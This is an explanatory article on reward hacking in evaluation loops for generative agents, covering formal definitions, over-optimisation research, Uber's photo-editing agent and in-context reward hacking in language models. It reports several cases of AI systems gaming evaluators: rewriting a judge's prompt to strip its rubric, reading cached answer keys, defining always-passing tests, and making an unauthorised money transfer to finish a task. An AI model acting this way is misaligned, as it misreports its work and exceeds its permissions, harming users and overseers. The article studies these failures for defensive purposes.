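# Reward hacking in evaluation loops for generative agents, and how offline tests, online feedback and guardrails are combined

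## How a score and its purpose come apart under optimisation

Some universities reject their most qualified applicants to appear more selective and rise in the ratings. The ratings treat selectivity as a sign of quality, but a university can become more selective without improving its quality. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares this practice to failures of automated systems with the same structure, such as a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. In machine learning, such failures are called reward hacking.

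The problem matters for generative agents, systems that produce text, code or images, because developers often improve them against an automatic score. Human judgement is slow and expensive, while a checking model can grade every draft. For example, an agent at Uber edits food photographs against an automatic checker. The *evaluator* is whatever scores the agent's output, which may be a model, a written rubric, a test suite, human labels or signals from users. It gives a *proxy score*, a number that stands in for the *true aim*. The true aim is what the designers want, and they can usually measure it only in part or at high cost. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy score without advancing the true aim, or while setting it back.

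Writing about monetary economics in 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it.

Skalse and colleagues gave the idea a formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

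$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, so the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair, even though the proxy still ignores the kitchen. But Skalse and colleagues proved that once the robot may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, the only unhackable pairs are those in which one of the two rewards is constant.

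Almost any useful proxy is hackable in principle, but this tells an engineer little about whether a particular training run will go wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and reward hacking occurs when an optimised policy earns less true reward than that base. A team can test for this, at least roughly, by comparing a new version with the old one. The test misses a common, milder failure in which the proxy score rises but the true reward stays the same.

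### Three places to close the loop

In a closed loop, the evaluator's assessment of one output shapes the next output or the next version of the agent. The shortest loop works on a single output. The agent either revises a draft after the evaluator scores it, or draws $n$ candidates and returns the one with the highest score (best-of-$n$ sampling). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that best-of-$n$ can return only what the base model already produces. Its exposure to a flaw in the evaluator therefore depends on how often the base model's outputs trigger the flaw and how many outputs are drawn. If one output in a thousand gets a high score it doesn't deserve, sixteen draws include such an output about 1.6% of the time and a thousand draws about 63% of the time. The harm is limited to that output unless someone stores what the loop found.

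Retraining the model's weights with reinforcement learning goes further, because it makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A behaviour that was very rare in the base model can then become routine on every later input. Nobody can identify the exploit by reading the weights, so it is visible only in what the model does.

The remaining option is to leave the weights alone and rewrite what surrounds them, which engineers call the harness. *Self-Harness* (2026) includes the agent's instructions, tools and memory in this term. *RRSI* (2026) describes the usual loop: the agent runs on a set of tasks, a language model reads the traces and proposes changes, and the version that scores best on the same tasks becomes the current one. People can read, compare and undo these changes, but one accepted line affects a whole class of later inputs, and a small edit can change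 behaviour greatly.

A loop of this kind can also exploit the software around the evaluator. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on prompt-rewriting loops in production, describes an optimiser that rewrote the instructions for a language model judge rating code from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, so the software fell back to a default rating of 3, which was closer to the human average than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s. Measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the empty prompt. In another case, a rewritten prompt adopted the judge's favoured vocabulary, which raised the pass rate for its stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% but left its precision at finding defects unchanged. These are one engineer's reports, from test suites of 9 to 100 cases, so they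 show that such exploits occur but give little indication of how often.

### The best of sixteen

A small calculation shows how much of a rising score reflects true quality. Suppose each candidate has a true quality $V$, normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the evaluator reports a proxy score $U = V + X$, where $X$ is an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. The variance of $U$ is then 2 and its standard deviation about 1.41. The largest of sixteen draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the highest proxy score among sixteen candidates averages $1.77 \times 1.41$, or about 2.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean.

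Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the true part. With both means at zero it reads

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

When the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and true quality rises by only about 1.25. With a perfect evaluator, it would rise by 1.77. The rest of the increase in score comes from evaluator error, because the top-scoring candidate tends to be one that the evaluator overrated. This is fairly benign, since more candidates still mean better output and anyone who knows the two variances can discount the score accordingly.

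The discount works only if the error has thin tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed when the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, a very high score nearly always comes from an ordinary candidate with an enormous error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when quality and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, the average quality of candidates above a threshold eventually falls back towards the average of the whole pool as the threshold keeps rising. At sixteen candidates some gain may survive, but stricter selection eventually removes it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this useless outcome weak Goodhart and distinguish it from a strong form, in which further optimisation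 does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models (models trained to predict human judgements) and found score distributions broadly consistent with thin tails. That is reassuring up to a point. They thought it likely that real errors are not independent of quality, and dependence can cause a decline without any heavy tail. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works through the case where right answers score higher on average ($\mu_c > \mu_w$) but the scores of wrong answers spread more widely ($\sigma_w > \sigma_c$). With normal distributions, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

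$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

candidates. If the averages differ by one point and the spreads by a quarter of a point, the crossover comes near 3,000. If the spreads differ by half a point, it comes near 7. Sixteen can already be too many.

A trained agent usually does worse than the independent-error calculation predicts, because that calculation assumes the evaluator's mistakes are random, and training reinforces mistakes that follow a pattern. If a reward model overrates long answers, each update makes long answers more common, and the outputs grow longer until they fall outside the range of examples on which the reward model was trained. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart, as distinct from the regressional Goodhart in the best-of-sixteen example, and suspect it caused most of the declines in true quality they saw. Under regressional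 Goodhart alone, true quality could never fall while the proxy score rose.

They set aside the further possibility that a model might actively manipulate its evaluator, because their 2022 models were too weak to do so. Something close to this has since happened in practice. Wahi describes agents that read cached answer keys from their environment and scored 100%, although their true capability was 68%.

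### The KL penalty

The standard defence in training is a charge for moving away from a trusted starting point. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy score, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

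$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The penalty is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as $\pi$ assigns more probability to outputs that $\pi_0$ rarely produced. The weight $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. The hope is that the evaluator's scores are still accurate enough to be useful when $\pi$ stays near $\pi_0$.

The exact solution of this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales. If the evaluator overrates an output by one point, the output's weight before rescaling is therefore about 2.7 times too large at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 times too large at $\beta = 0.1$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) states more generally that the effect of errors in the proxy grows exponentially as the penalty falls.

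The KL penalty limits the average change in behaviour without distinguishing good changes from bad ones, so it can allow a small change that is very bad. Kwa and colleagues proved that with a heavy-tailed proxy score, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence. For example, suppose the scoring error exceeds 1,000 points once in a million outputs. A model that produces such outputs once in a thousand raises its average score by at least about a point, with a KL divergence of roughly 0.006. Training may not find those policies, and a bounded score rules them out.

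Performance has also fallen in practice while divergence stayed small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment on legal reasoning in which accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.50 to 0.33 between training steps 15 and 45. The proxy reward rose over the same period, and the KL divergence never reached 0.01.

A heavier KL penalty suppresses hacking but can also limit improvement. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports coding experiments in which models learned to define a test function that always passes. Raising the KL weight reduced this, but largely by preventing useful change, and accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model. The penalty also keeps the model close to the reference model's mixture of good and bad answers. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a setting where training alone would have reached a better mixture, so a strong penalty cut accuracy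 from 0.978 to 0.821. Perhaps for reasons like these, some recent training recipes omit the penalty, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

### Over-optimisation curves

Most of the quantitative work here builds on Gao and colleagues, who in 2022 measured how far one can optimise against a reward model before true quality falls. Human labels would have cost too much, so a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers instead. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised language models of the GPT-3 series against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

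The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold scores fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline ($\beta$ is no longer the penalty weight). The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted a run up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data already seen. Larger reward models and more data weakened the decline, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. In a comparison of only two sizes, the larger language model did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold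 score attainable at a given divergence.

Later experiments have mostly found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found that reward-model scores rose continuously in counselling and creative-writing tasks while external benchmarks eventually declined. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also supports the earlier finding on the KL penalty, since reward hacking was similar across penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1.

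Two revisions matter. A rise followed by a fall is only one possible curve: *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives three others, namely steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline that later reverses. And Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap that Gao and colleagues had left open, the role of the amount of preference data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

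$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

A larger budget helps only up to about $\log M$, and beyond that the optimiser may exploit the proxy's errors. The predicted gain grows slowly with data, rising by about a tenth, constants aside, when the number of comparisons goes from 30,000 to 300,000. Their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, support slow growth convincingly, though for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fits about as well as its square root. Like the 2022 study, they used no human labels, and they reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training one. It is therefore still unclear how closely these curves track real human judgement.

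### Before and after release

*Offline evaluation* means testing a version on stored data before releasing it to users. The tests are repeatable, and a bad version harms nobody. Teams often keep a golden dataset, a fixed set of examples with trusted human labels. But if a loop repeatedly selects versions using the same cases, the score on those cases becomes another proxy. Wahi therefore keeps a frozen set of cases hidden from the optimiser and raises a warning when the pass rate improves on the visible cases but not on the hidden ones. Even hidden cases cover only what someone thought to store. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adversarial prompts and safety tests alongside held-out human judgements.

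*Online feedback* is evidence from the deployed system: what users do, how they rate it, what they complain about, and samples of production output that people label afterwards. It covers situations that no stored dataset contains, and it can be used to update the evaluator. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of periodically training a new reward model. Under simplifying assumptions that they did not test, splitting the same amount of optimisation into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, so each doubling of the number of rounds raises the score by the same amount. Fresh labels do not reduce the regressional part, which is the halving in the best-of-sixteen example. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining. User signals are a proxy score too, and a loop that trains on them can exploit them.

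A *guardrail* is a limit that must hold regardless of the main score. A penalty within the score is weaker, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Suppose a photo editor's score deducts three points for an invented ingredient. An edit that adds a garnish and gains four points for appeal still raises the score by one point, but a guardrail would reject it. Engineers can enforce a guardrail by checking finished outputs or by making it a constraint in training. Either way, it works only as well as the method used to detect breaches. If the detector is a learned model, optimisation will favour the breaches it misses.

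A *gate* is a pass-or-fail check that an output or a new version must clear before anyone uses it. It can test guardrails, offline scores or both. The gate in Wahi's early prototype checked only measured error, so it let through a judge without a rubric. In the later design, a change must pass mechanical checks and then be approved by a language-model reviewer, which cannot overrule a mechanical rejection. The system keeps the change only if the measured pass rate does not fall, and it restores the last good version if repeated repairs fail. However, the optimiser receives the reason for each rejection and retains it through up to three retries, and Wahi acknowledges that this kind of loop can end up optimising for the grader instead of the task.

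## Uber's food-photo agent: editing against an automatic checker

Uber Eats adds millions of menu items every month, and many of the photos come from small restaurants that lack the time, skill or money for a professional shoot. Uber has built an agent that improves these photos automatically. Gupta and Chopra (2026), who work on Uber's computer vision team, described the system in a conference talk, *Building Closed-Loop Evals for a Multimodal Agent at Uber Scale*. They called their account simplified but representative of the production system.

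Uber wants the food to look better, but the picture should still match the dish the customer receives. Chopra said that a meaningful fraction of customers distrust anything AI-generated. The edit should also preserve the restaurant's brand and avoid making all restaurants look the same. Chopra expects that sameness if one prompt edits every photo. No simple formula can compute these qualities from the pixels, so Uber uses models to grade the edits and treats the grades as the proxy score.

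### One photograph, from upload to menu

One of Gupta's examples is a photo of a bowl of sweet potato fries. A multimodal model, which reads both images and text, first describes the photo, using the menu text and other metadata. A router grades this description against pass-or-fail criteria, then either skips the photo, which leaves the original on the menu, or sends it for enhancement.

Skipping is useful because every edit carries some risk. Gupta showed a good photo of a cheeseburger that the router had wrongly sent for enhancement, which costs computing time and may make the picture worse. Another photo showed six chicken wings, while the menu promised eight pieces. An editing model that receives both the picture and the text may generate two extra wings to make them agree. (Uber tests the router separately, against human labels.)

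The photo of the fries went to the enhancement stage, where the system writes an editing prompt for each image, based on the description and the router's notes on what needs improving, and an image model makes the edit. A checker, which Uber calls a QA agent, then examines the result for faults in plating, faithfulness, colour and other properties. It rejected the first edit of the fries because the portion size was wrong and the plating looked unrealistic. The system sent those reasons back to the prompt-writing step with the original inputs, and the second edit passed.

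The loop allows up to $K$ attempts, but Uber has not disclosed the value of $K$. If every attempt fails, the restaurant keeps its original photo, which Gupta calls a coverage hit. An edit that passes must still clear post-processing and a final check, called publish-ready QA, before it reaches the menu. The system logs each step in one flat record per photo, so engineers and product managers can look up why an edit went through.

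Experiments on other editing agents support some of these choices. *IMAGAgent* (2026) compares several kinds of feedback, using the same tools and maximum number of retries. Retrying based on a score alone, or generating three edits and keeping the best, gave only limited improvements over no feedback. This supports Uber's choice to return the reasons for a rejection.

Starting each attempt from the original photo, as Uber appears to do, also seems wise. *EditAgent* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods with the same limit of four generated images. One method kept editing its own last result. The other generated two edits from the original and, if the judge accepted neither, revised the prompt and generated two more from the original. Five professional Photoshop editors, comparing the results blind on 144 requests, preferred the second method in 102 cases and the first in 28,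 with 14 ties. Small errors accumulate when a model edits its own output, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect because the preferred method also generated its candidates in pairs. *EditThinker* (2025) also returns to the source image, in a loop closer to Uber's. A model criticises the current edit, rewrites the instruction and applies it to the source image again, stopping at a score of 8 or after five rounds.

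### What counts as better

Uber's checker compares the edited photo with the original and returns yes, no or unsure on whether the edit is better. Uber agreed on a definition of "better" with its product, design, policy and legal teams, and keeps most of the details private. Chopra disclosed four of the criteria: the edit should be faithful, complete, natural and realistic. Uber has not disclosed how the criteria combine into a verdict.

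One edit added shrimp to a dish that had none, so it fails on faithfulness. Another removed the sauce beneath some sushi, so it fails on completeness. Either picture could look good on its own, and only a comparison with the original reveals the error.

Automatic judges seem to catch more errors when they compare outputs. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four vision-language models noticed errors planted in good outputs, such as a changed object or a shadow falling the wrong way, in more than 4,000 cases. The models did worst when they scored one output at a time and best when they chose between the good version and the damaged one, although even then they missed some errors. In some settings they missed more than half. A judge would sometimes describe the error correctly in its explanation but leave it out of the score, so part of the problem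 would be missing from a log that keeps only verdicts.

Removed sauce may be harder to detect than added shrimp. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) erased an expected part from each of 118 photographs, such as the engines of an aeroplane, and asked ten models whether the part was visible. The models were right at least 93% of the time on the original photographs, but only 44% to 75% of the time on the edited ones. After each model's first answer, the researchers gave it a simulated detector result indicating that the part was missing, yet eight of the ten still scored below 75%. The sample is small, newer models may do better, and the models saw only one image, whereas Uber's checker also has the original. But the checker could still fail to notice that sauce has been removed if its model expects sauce under sushi.

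Enhanced photos are also hard to judge because a good edit changes little. Xu and colleagues asked five professional retouchers to mark every usable edit in 600 sets of candidates, then measured how often a judge's top choice was one of them. For enhancement edits, an off-the-shelf model that looked at the source and one candidate at a time, the arrangement closest to Uber's, chose a usable edit in 65.0% of sets. When the same model saw all the candidates side by side, the figure fell to 36.8%. It rose to 80.3% when the judge also received a "verification record", which included a map of changed pixels, close-ups of the edited region and measured colours. A map of changed pixels could help Uber's checker find missing sauce.

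Someone also has to decide what faithfulness covers. Under a strict definition, the edited image shows nothing that the original did not. The Decoder's *Uber Eats uses AI to turn real meals into picture-perfect dishes* reports that Uber's feature can move food onto other plates and make portions look bigger. Engadget's *Uber Eats is stuffing AI slop into your meal* describes an example from Uber's press release in which close-ups became wider shots of plated dishes, so a model had to generate whatever lay outside the original frame. These articles may describe a different version of the system from the one in the talk, where the checker rejected the fries partly for their portion size. Still, they show that whether a change such as a new plate counts as a violation depends on whether the rubric applies faithfulness to the whole picture or only to the food.

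The checker returns an unsure verdict when the images don't settle the question. In a photo of wontons, neither the original nor the edit clearly showed eight pieces, so the checker could not confirm the quantity. Chopra said the system would reject such an edit in production. The restaurant then keeps an original that is just as unclear, but Uber hasn't added anything doubtful. Sending this verdict back as a problem to fix would be risky, because the obvious way to make eight wontons countable is to invent some. Gupta and Chopra did not say whether an unsure verdict triggers another attempt.

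The verdict's usefulness also depends on how well the model registers doubt, which varies a good deal between models. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "visible but hard to see" for 39.8% of the erased parts and called only 16.1% clearly visible. Qwen 3.5 Flash called 51.7% clearly visible and almost never answered "hard to see". A checker like Qwen 3.5 Flash would rarely use an unsure option.

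### The generic ceramic bowl

Chopra described one of the examples as reward hacking. The checker rejected the agent's first edit of a photo, which was fairly creative. The next edit overcorrected and fell back on a generic ceramic bowl. It changed many pixels, but Chopra did not consider it a meaningful improvement.

It is unclear from the talk whether the checker accepted the bowl, and the label "reward hacking" fits only if it did. In that case, the verdict went from no to yes while the photo got no better in any way that matters, so the proxy score rose without serving the true aim. This would be a mild case, since a dull bowl doesn't mislead anyone about the food. If the checker rejected the bowl, the proxy score never rose and the gate worked as intended. "Overcorrection" would then be the better word, because the agent overreacted to criticism. Chopra presented the bowl in a series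 of failures, at least some of which the criteria had caught, so it is quite possible that the checker rejected it.

This loop doesn't change any model weights, but the definition of reward hacking does not require training. As with best-of-$n$ sampling, the harm is limited to the one photo unless Uber's separate process for retuning the agents' instructions reinforces the behavior.

The checker's feedback probably explains the retreat. A rejection gives the prompt-writing step a list of faults to avoid but little guidance on how much improvement would be enough, so the safest revision is to drop whatever was distinctive. Comparing the edit with the original should in principle catch this, since the edit would be no better.

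However, comparing one photo with its edit cannot detect sameness across photos. A plain ceramic bowl might slightly improve each of a thousand photos, but the menus would then fill up with identical bowls, creating the uniform marketplace Chopra wants to avoid. To detect this, Uber would need to measure many published images together, such as by tracking how often edits for different restaurants end up with the same tableware.

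### One attempt or five

Retries can lower the quality of what an agent publishes even if the agent learns nothing about its checker. Suppose the checker passes 90% of good edits and 10% of bad ones. For 80% of photos, each attempt has a 75% chance of producing a good edit. For the other 20%, every attempt produces a bad one, perhaps because the image model cannot handle the dish. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Uber.

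On an ordinary photo, an attempt passes with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$. On a hopeless photo it passes with probability 0.10, and whatever passes is bad. With $K$ attempts, the share of photos that end up with a published edit is

$$0.8\,(1-0.3^K) + 0.2\,(1-0.9^K).$$

| Attempts allowed | Photos with a published edit | Bad share of all published edits | Bad share of edits accepted on the last attempt |
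|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 8.4% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 83.3% | 9.8% | 27.0% |
| 4 | 86.2% | 11.3% | 50.9% |
| 5 | 88.0% | 12.5% | 75.2% |

Allowing five attempts instead of one raises the publication rate from 58% to 88%, but it also raises the share of published edits that are bad from 6.9% to 12.5%. This happens even though the checker is equally accurate on every attempt, because ordinary photos pass early and the later attempts go mostly to photos that can only produce bad edits. On the fifth attempt, three in four accepted edits are bad. If a bad edit does four times as much harm as a good edit does good, the third attempt already does more harm than good.

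Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same mechanism in programming. They generated 200 solutions per task, used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker, and used a much larger set of hidden tests to find out which accepted solutions were wrong. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and wrong acceptances became more common among the hard tasks that remained. This increase was steep for some models and gentle for others, and the researchers could not explain the difference. When a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. When the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all. The models are old by now, but the argument requires only that some tasks be much harder than others for the model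 in use.

Image editing does appear to have such hard cases. In the 600 sets that retouchers labelled for Xu and colleagues, a general-purpose editor produced nothing usable in 256 (42.7%). A specialised method, such as a dedicated tool for removing objects or adjusting light, succeeded in 175 of those. When a judge chose among several samples from the general editor, the chosen edit was usable in 45.2% of sets, against 68.2% when the judge could also choose from the specialised methods. This suggests that changing the tool often helps more than another attempt with the same one, although each set held only two to four candidates and the general editor might have succeeded with more attempts.

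Uber has run into this kind of limit too. In one edit, the plate covered part of the sauce, which Chopra attributed to weaknesses in the frontier image models Uber uses. Uber sometimes reports such problems to the models' developers.

The calculation assumes that the checker has a fresh 10% chance of error on each new attempt. This is reasonable if attempts fail in different ways, such as a wrong garnish in one and a missing sauce in the next, because eventually one will have a fault that the checker misses. If every attempt on a photo has the same fault, the checker either catches it every time or misses it on the first attempt, so retries don't let through any more bad edits.

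Feedback tends to make the loop's failures more varied, since each revision removes the faults that the checker flagged and leaves those it missed. If this doubled the pass rate of bad edits on hopeless photos to 20% from the second attempt onwards, about 17% of published edits would be bad after five attempts. But feedback may also rescue photos that blind repetition never would, possibly including the fries. Only human labels on accepted edits, sorted by attempt number, would show which effect is larger. Uber's logs should make that analysis possible, but the talk included no such figures.

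### Pass at K

Gupta measures the editing loop with "pass at K", described as the pass rate at the $K$th iteration, and expects it to rise with more iterations because the agent receives more feedback. The description could mean either the share of photos accepted within $K$ attempts or the share accepted on attempt $K$ among the photos that reach it.

In the example above, the first quantity rises from 58% to 88% over five attempts, while the second falls from 58% to about 13%. The first can never fall because a photo that has passed stays passed. It rises in the example even though the loop uses no feedback, so an increase would not show that feedback works. The second quantity is more informative, but it is hard to interpret when the remaining photos get harder with each attempt. A cleaner test would split the rejected photos at random and retry half with the checker's reasons and half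 without them.

Under either reading, pass at K counts the checker's approvals, so it is a proxy score that counts a bad edit as a success if the checker approves it. Anyone who tunes the agent to raise pass at K would also need to measure the share of approved edits that people judge to be bad.

### A second check

Uber deliberately repeats some checks. The final check covers policy, reviews the image more generally and looks again for faults that earlier steps should have caught. Chopra explained this with the Swiss cheese model, in which every layer of defence has holes but a failure gets through only where the holes line up.

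How much the final check helps depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose that, like the first check, it passes 90% of good edits and 10% of bad ones, and that its mistakes are independent of the first check's. After five attempts, it cuts the bad share of published edits from 12.5% to 1.6%. It also rejects some good edits, and the share of photos with a published edit falls from 88% to 70%. If the final check misses exactly the same faults as the first, the bad share stays at 12.5%.

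Studies of automatic judges suggest that real pairs fall well short of independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between the errors of nine language-model judges on a text task. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

With $k = 9$ and $\bar\phi = 0.39$, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect this on fewer than one item in the whole set. If the errors of Uber's two checks were correlated to the same degree, the second check would pass about 45% of the bad edits that the first passed. The bad share would then fall to about 6.5%, which is an improvement but still well above 1.6%.

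Checking with a different model may not be enough, because different models can make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Both studies concern text judges, so the exact figures may not carry over to photographs. But vision-language models also share blind spots, as all ten models in the missing-parts experiment showed.

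Giving the second check different evidence, such as measured colours or a pixel-level map of changes, is more promising. OpenAI's developer guide *Image Evals for Image Generation and Editing Use Cases* (2026) includes an example with a coffee-shop flyer. A model that looked at the flyer passed its text as exactly right, but a second check, which extracted the text and compared it with a stored list, failed it. The fault was apparently in the list, which omitted the shop's name and had dots and long dashes where the prompt had asked for hyphens. So a different kind of check brings its own errors, but here they were easy to trace, and the disagreement showed where to look.

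In the system Gupta and Chopra described, the first checker's reasons shape the next edit, but the final check runs only after the loop has finished, so revisions cannot adapt to it while the system is working on a single photo. If Uber also sent the final check's reasons back to the prompt-writing step, the loop would optimise against that check too, and the check would lose some of its value as an outside test.

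### Instacart's PIXEL

Instacart's *Introducing PIXEL* describes a similar loop for pictures that the grocery delivery company generates from scratch, such as cuts of meat. A language model writes a prompt and an image model produces a picture. A language model also writes questions suited to the project, such as whether the image has a warm neutral background or contains anything other than food, and a vision-language model answers them. If too few answers are satisfactory, the failed questions go into a revised prompt, and the process repeats until the image passes. Instacart mentions no limit on the number of attempts.

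An image passes if it meets enough of the questions, whereas a strict gate would require it to meet them all. If there were ten questions and a threshold of eight, a picture of the wrong cut of meat could pass because of its lighting and background. The real numbers are not public, and curated questions may reduce this risk. OpenAI's guide is stricter, with essential requirements marked pass-or-fail and other qualities graded separately. Instacart's pictures also have no original for comparison, so the questions have to specify what the product should look like.

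According to Instacart, the loop raised the approval rate from its human judges from 20% to 85%. This is better evidence than a rising pass rate from the checker, because people outside the loop made the final judgement. But the company doesn't report the sample size, the number of attempts per image or the error rates of the model that answers the questions. It also introduced tested prompt templates and models fine-tuned on its own products, and it doesn't separate their effect from the loop's.

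It is also unclear which images the 85% refers to. If people reviewed only the images that had passed the automatic check, the figure could rise sharply even if no image improved. Suppose one generated image in five is good, in line with the initial approval rate, and the checker passes 90% of good images and 4% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 images, it passes 180 good ones and 32 bad ones, so reviewers who saw only those would approve 85%. The increase would come entirely from discarding the other 788 images, 20 of them good, and not from the revised prompts. To distinguish filtering from improvement, Instacart would need to report how many products ended up with an approved image and how many attempts that took.

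## Language-model agents that revise their work to raise a score

It is unclear whether Uber's generic ceramic bowl was a case of reward hacking, but experiments on language models give stronger evidence that a loop of feedback and revision can produce it. The model's earlier attempts and the feedback on them stay in its context, the text it reads before writing the next attempt, and that can be enough to steer it towards a higher score at the expense of the true aim. Researchers call this *in-context reward hacking*. It leaves the model itself unchanged, unlike the hacks that Cursor's coding agent learned through training on its users' responses.

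### Changing the output and changing the plan

*Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, a 2024 conference talk by Pan, Jones and colleagues, described two mechanisms. One is *output refinement*, in which the model keeps rewriting the same product in response to feedback. In one experiment, a model rewrote tweets to increase engagement, with simulated people as the audience. The tweets became more engaging and also more toxic.

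In *policy refinement*, the model changes its plan of action in response to feedback. Suppose an agent tries to pay a bill and gets an error message because the account lacks funds. The agent may then move money from another account without authorisation. The new plan completes the task, but the score does not reflect the harm of the unauthorised transfer.

In the experiments, both effects grew with the number of feedback rounds, so a test that stops after one attempt would understate them. Pan, Jones and colleagues therefore recommend testing over more rounds, injecting unusual observations and simulating several feedback loops at once. They also argue that better prompts are not enough, because people forget to state safety limits and models do not always follow stated ones. Larger models did not solve the problem either.

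### Five rounds of essay editing

Engagement and toxicity are different goals, so the tweet experiment does not show whether a model's score can drift away from human judgement of the quality it is supposed to measure. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* with 23 personal essays written for college applications. One copy of a model, the judge, graded each essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall score and wrote advice. Another copy, the author, rewrote the essay, and the process ran for five rounds. The researchers then paid 23 people with a background in the humanities to grade the essays by the same rubric. Three of them graded each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run.

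With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both scores kept rising only for conventions. On the other qualities, the human scores either stopped improving after the first round or declined in the last few.

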